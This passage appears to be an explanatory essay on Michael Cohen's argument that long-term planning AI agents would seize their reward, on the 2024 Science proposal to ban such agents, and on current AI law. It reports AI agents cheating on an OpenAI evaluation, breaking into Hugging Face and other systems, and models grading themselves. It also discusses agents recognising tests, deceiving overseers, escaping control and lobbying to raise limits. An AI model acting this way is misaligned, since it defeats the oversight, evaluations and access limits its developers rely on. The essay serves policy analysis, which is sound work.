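When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, some of those remaining decided to wait, and one told the others that the route no longer worked. An agent that had organized much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the others found no link between the company and the systems that ran its task. Its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. An agent seeking lasting power would have had a reason to keep access to a company that so many AI developers use, even if that access didn't help with the current task.

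This fits a model with a short horizon better than one that plans to protect its reward forever. But none of the cases gave an agent much chance to show that kind of long-term planning. Nobody could take the grades away from the models that graded themselves. The model in the 2024 experiment edited a file that didn't set its real reward. And METR saw no sign that the agents in the Hugging Face attack gained control of the scorer or found a general way to fool it. Many of those agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside shut them down.

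METR's evidence also has limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of the same model had joined the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, and OpenAI had set July 13 as the end of the review period. OpenAI says that agents compromised more of its systems over the next six days, when they may have had better opportunities to tamper with their records or the scorer.

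## The proposal to forbid dangerous long-term planning agents

If the reward-seizure argument is right, a capable long-term planning agent would behave well until it could safely take control of its reward. Its developers might not notice the danger until they could no longer stop the agent. Some people who make the argument therefore want laws that forbid building such agents.

In 2022, Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Conversation that governments could perhaps ban artificial agents that plan over the long term, using extensive computation, in environments that include people. Each condition would exempt some systems. BoMAI doesn't plan beyond its current episode, the toy agents in *AIXIjs* use little computation, and a chess program's environment doesn't include people.

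They also hoped that persuasion might work, because few groups were trying to build very advanced reinforcement learning agents. That hope looks weaker now that large AI companies routinely train language models to act as agents. Their warning to armed forces still applies. An agent focused on securing its own reward would not work as a weapon, because its owner could not control what it attacked.

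### What the 2024 proposal would forbid

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell turned the suggestion into a proposal for regulators. Their central rule is that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents), and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

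A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. This is the paper's definition, as given by the host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast in a 2024 interview with Cohen.

The definition of a long-term planning agent doesn't mention reward. Cohen calls reinforcement learning agents with long horizons the central example, but a paperclip maximizer would also qualify. Cohen and colleagues argue that an AI built to maximize reward has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if those people will at some point withhold its reward. They also think long-term planners in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape control. So doubting that trained models pursue reward isn't enough to refute the case for the law.

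Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless and some would be magnificent. He would still forbid all of them above a certain level of ability, because nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control but wouldn't. He would relax the law once researchers learned how.

### Why passing a test proves little

Governments usually let companies sell a dangerous kind of product once tests show that a particular model is safe. Cohen and colleagues think this can't work for long-term planning agents. A realistic test of whether an agent would escape has to give it a chance to escape, and the agent might succeed. If the chance is fake, a capable agent may realize this and behave well so that its developers deploy it.

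Suppose regulators think an agent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe agent always passes the test. A dangerous one passes only if it recognizes the test, which happens with probability $d$. After a pass, the chance that the agent is dangerous is

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{d}{1+d}$$

If dangerous agents recognize one test in ten, a pass lowers the regulators' estimate of the chance that an agent is dangerous from 50 percent to 9 percent. If they recognize nine in ten, a pass lowers it only to 47 percent. Cohen warns in the interview that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that such tests work, all on agents too weak to recognize them.

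The argument is weaker if an agent can't be sure whether a chance to escape is real. An agent that had often seen fake chances might not take a real one, so frequent tests could deter it even if they revealed nothing, but only for as long as the fakes were convincing.

Tests are least useful for agents with long planning horizons, which have an incentive to wait until they are deployed before misbehaving. This is a good reason for the law to single out such agents.

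The Hugging Face attack, which began during an OpenAI evaluation, shows that a test can do harm even when the agents aren't trying to take over.

Developers could instead use AI supervisors, with slightly weaker AIs overseeing stronger ones in a long chain. Cohen thinks this fails if the supervisors are also reinforcement learners, because an agent that took control could give every supervisor the maximum reward. The supervisors would only have to let it take control. He is much more comfortable with a chain of AIs that imitate people, which he compares to a human organization.

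### Marking out dangerous systems

Without reliable tests, regulators would have to judge an agent by what went into making it. Cohen proposes that they list the abilities an agent would need to escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the resources and the kind of training that could produce them. Osogami (2025) writes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that the *Science* proposal counts a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers used enough resources that it might have those abilities.

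The obvious resource to measure is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Cohen calls it a crude measure and doesn't commit to a threshold for the law. He first mentions 10 to the power of "20 something", then says it may be 10 to the 30-something.

Cohen and colleagues would also require reporting and control production, to prevent developers from building forbidden agents. Production controls matter because a legal system could need little more work to become an illegal one. Cohen would exempt systems that do little more than imitate people, however well they do it. But he says such a system might need superhuman internal abilities to predict human behavior well, and that someone might be able to draw out those abilities by retraining it for another goal. Regulators would therefore need to keep track of powerful imitators even if the law allowed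 them.

### Three systems under the definition

A chess program fits most of the definition. Its plans are sequences of moves, and it selects those it rates as likely to win. Whether it plans over a long horizon depends on whether the horizon is measured in moves or hours. The program would still be legal, because something that can only move chess pieces can't take over infrastructure. But if regulators judged ability by compute alone, a company that used an enormous amount of compute on chess could break the law.

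A chatbot trained on human ratings probably falls outside the definition. People rate a reply soon after they read it, so training favors replies that please them now. Cohen says chatbots are technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because most of their ability comes from imitating human text.

Such a chatbot can still write a ten-year business plan. It seems to matter whether its developers built it to prefer plans that would work over ten years or plans that look good to raters. If they rewarded it for its users' profits a year later instead of for raters' approval, they would be training it towards a long-term goal, although users might notice no difference.

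The hardest case to classify is a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks. Suppose a company gives an agent two days to write a piece of software and rewards it if the result works. The agent plans, and training favors plans that succeed at the end. It is a long-term planning agent if two days counts as long, but the definition doesn't specify a length of time. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get a pass on their hacking benchmark, so they might qualify too. It is less clear that they were dangerously capable, since breaking into one company is far short of taking over a country's infrastructure.

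A developer could also dispute the words "designed" and "expects". It could say that its network just outputs the next action and doesn't compare plans, and researchers often can't see enough of a network's workings to check. The law would be easier to apply if "designed" referred to the training. An agent would then count as a long-term planning agent if its developers rewarded it for distant results, whatever it came to want, and courts wouldn't have to decide whether Cohen or Turner was right about trained agents.

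### Measuring the horizon

Regulators would have trouble measuring an agent's horizon. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has a horizon of roughly 100 steps, which is under two minutes if it acts once a second but more than three months if it acts once a day. Developers could also divide a long project into short episodes and correct the rewards later, as the fictional company Magma did with Alex. And an agent's goals can extend beyond its episodes.

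METR's "time horizons" measure how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI completes with about a 50% success rate. They don't solve this problem, because an AI could finish a month of human work in an afternoon and care about nothing that happens afterward.

Osogami agrees that nobody should build long-term planning agents, but objects to using training compute to decide which are dangerous, because much of an agent's planning ability can come from computation it does while running, such as searching through possible plans. Regulators can't easily limit that computation, because several copies can split a search, or an agent can save and reuse its results.

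The proposal would limit how many actions an agent can take without human supervision. If there is enough evidence that every sequence of 99 actions carries very low risk, regulators could allow sequences of 100. Developers would have to tell regulators which actions the agent could take, how long it could act alone and what evidence they had that shorter sequences were safe. At the limit, the agent would have to stop or consult a person.

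Regulators can count actions more easily than they can find out how far ahead an agent plans. But an agent that needed 5,000 actions to take over would have a reason to behave perfectly while its limit was 4,999, so good behavior under a lower limit, like good behavior on a test, wouldn't show that a higher limit is safe. A limit on actions also wouldn't stop an agent from caring about the distant future, so it could use its last permitted action to persuade someone to raise the limit.

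Agents that work together are another problem. Osogami would count their joint actions, but he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. A regulator who checked each agent's actions separately during the Hugging Face attack would have missed most of the cooperation between agents.

Other researchers would restrict agents based on criteria other than their planning horizon. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling an AI's agency directly, as a property separate from its intelligence. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people rises as users give up more control.

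An earlier paper, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), suggests that a system above some threshold of agency could be kept out of sectors such as energy, finance and the military. This restriction would be easier to accept than a ban on building the system, but if Cohen is right, it would come too late, because an agent able to escape control could do so before anyone deployed it.

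### What a ban would cost

Many of the tasks people would most like to give an AI, such as running a project or developing a drug, require planning over months. The podcast's host suggests to Cohen that the law would also forbid systems that help people. Cohen agrees that there will "absolutely" be false positives. He says better research would reduce them, but he doubts anyone can draw a very tight boundary around the dangerous agents, and he thinks governments can't wait for one.

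Developers would still have some alternatives. Cohen says people could build an agent like BoMAI, although it couldn't interact quickly with the economy. The Scientist AI that he and Bengio later proposed would have no goals to plan for. Neither system could simply replace an agent that runs a business.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport claims that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on long-horizon agents with essentially no effect on their projected revenue. The claim is hard to believe if it includes the coding agents both companies sell, which can work through many steps without help. It is more plausible for agents that would pursue a goal for months. A law that banned only agents with horizons longer than several months would therefore cost companies much less than one that set the limit at a day, but it would also allow agents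 with plenty of time to do harm.

The ban would be hardest to justify if Turner is right that training rarely makes reward an agent's main aim, because many of the forbidden agents might then be harmless. Cohen's reply is partly that developers shouldn't build a very capable long-term planner because they can't show that it would be safe. This is persuasive if the risk is anywhere near as high as he believes, but less so to someone who thinks the risk is tiny, since nobody can prove that most new technologies are safe either.

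Cohen complains that academics tend to avoid the argument instead of finding a fault in it. Some tell him they don't speculate, and others say a different risk worries them more. Turner has objected to the argument itself, and his objection deserves an answer before a government bases a law on the claim that AIs will seek reward. The wider claim that long-term planners seek power would need a separate defense.

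### Getting every country to agree

A ban in one country might only move the work to another. In the interview, Cohen suggests treaties with ways to verify compliance, and limits on other countries' access to the resources needed to build forbidden agents. In the meantime, he thinks governments could restrict exports of the relevant hardware and require large companies to reveal more about their safety tests.

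In his 2022 essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimates the risk of catastrophe and the chance that various governments would pass a law ruling out dangerous agents. He says he had drafted such a law himself. His figures throughout the essay are deliberately optimistic.

| Outcome | Cohen's optimistic estimate |
|---|---|
| A practical law that would work if people obeyed it exists | 100% |
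| The European Union passes one | 90% |
| China passes one | 75% |
| The United States passes one | 60% |
| The United Kingdom, India, Canada, Australia or Switzerland passes one | 60% each |
| Saudi Arabia or Israel passes one | 50% each |
| Every wealthy place where developers would want to live passes one | 30% |
| Governments also enforce the laws successfully | 20% |

He gives a 50 percent chance that Iran and Russia either pass a law or fail to attract anyone who could build advanced AI. He gives separate odds for the researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who might move to wherever the work was still legal.

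The 30 percent figure depends on governments largely following each other. If they decided independently, multiplying Cohen's individual estimates would give a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that every condition held. He acknowledges that he is hoping for a strong correlation. Such a correlation is plausible if a treaty or a frightening accident moved many governments at once, but countries might also refuse to pass a law in order to get ahead of rivals that had passed one.

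By going from 30 to 20 percent, he gives enforcement a two in three chance once the laws exist. That seems optimistic, because the laws' central terms are hard to measure and governments would also have to enforce them against their own laboratories.

### The law in late 2026

No government appears to have adopted the proposal. The main laws on advanced AI set their thresholds by training compute and mostly require developers to document and report what they do.

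The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its provider then has extra duties, such as supplying technical documentation. Osogami estimates that training Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B took about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which puts it over the threshold whether or not anyone uses it for long-term planning. A smaller model could fall below the threshold even if it planned extensively while running.

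The act also requires companies to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident fits runaway agents poorly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property or the environment could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack. If an agent secretly took over its own reward channel, the takeover might not have to be reported until it caused one of these harms.

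In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also relied heavily on training compute, but President Trump later repealed it. California's governor vetoed a bill called SB 1047 in 2024. Cohen says the bill wasn't really about loss of control, because it dealt with AI that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which isn't yet in force, both define frontier models by a training-compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Neither law forbids a system based on how far ahead it plans or whether its developers used reinforcement learning.

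Some American lawmakers have begun to consider AI agents specifically. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) presents it as an attempt to encourage agents that work for their users, for example by finding the best deals, instead of letting online platforms use agents to control what people do.
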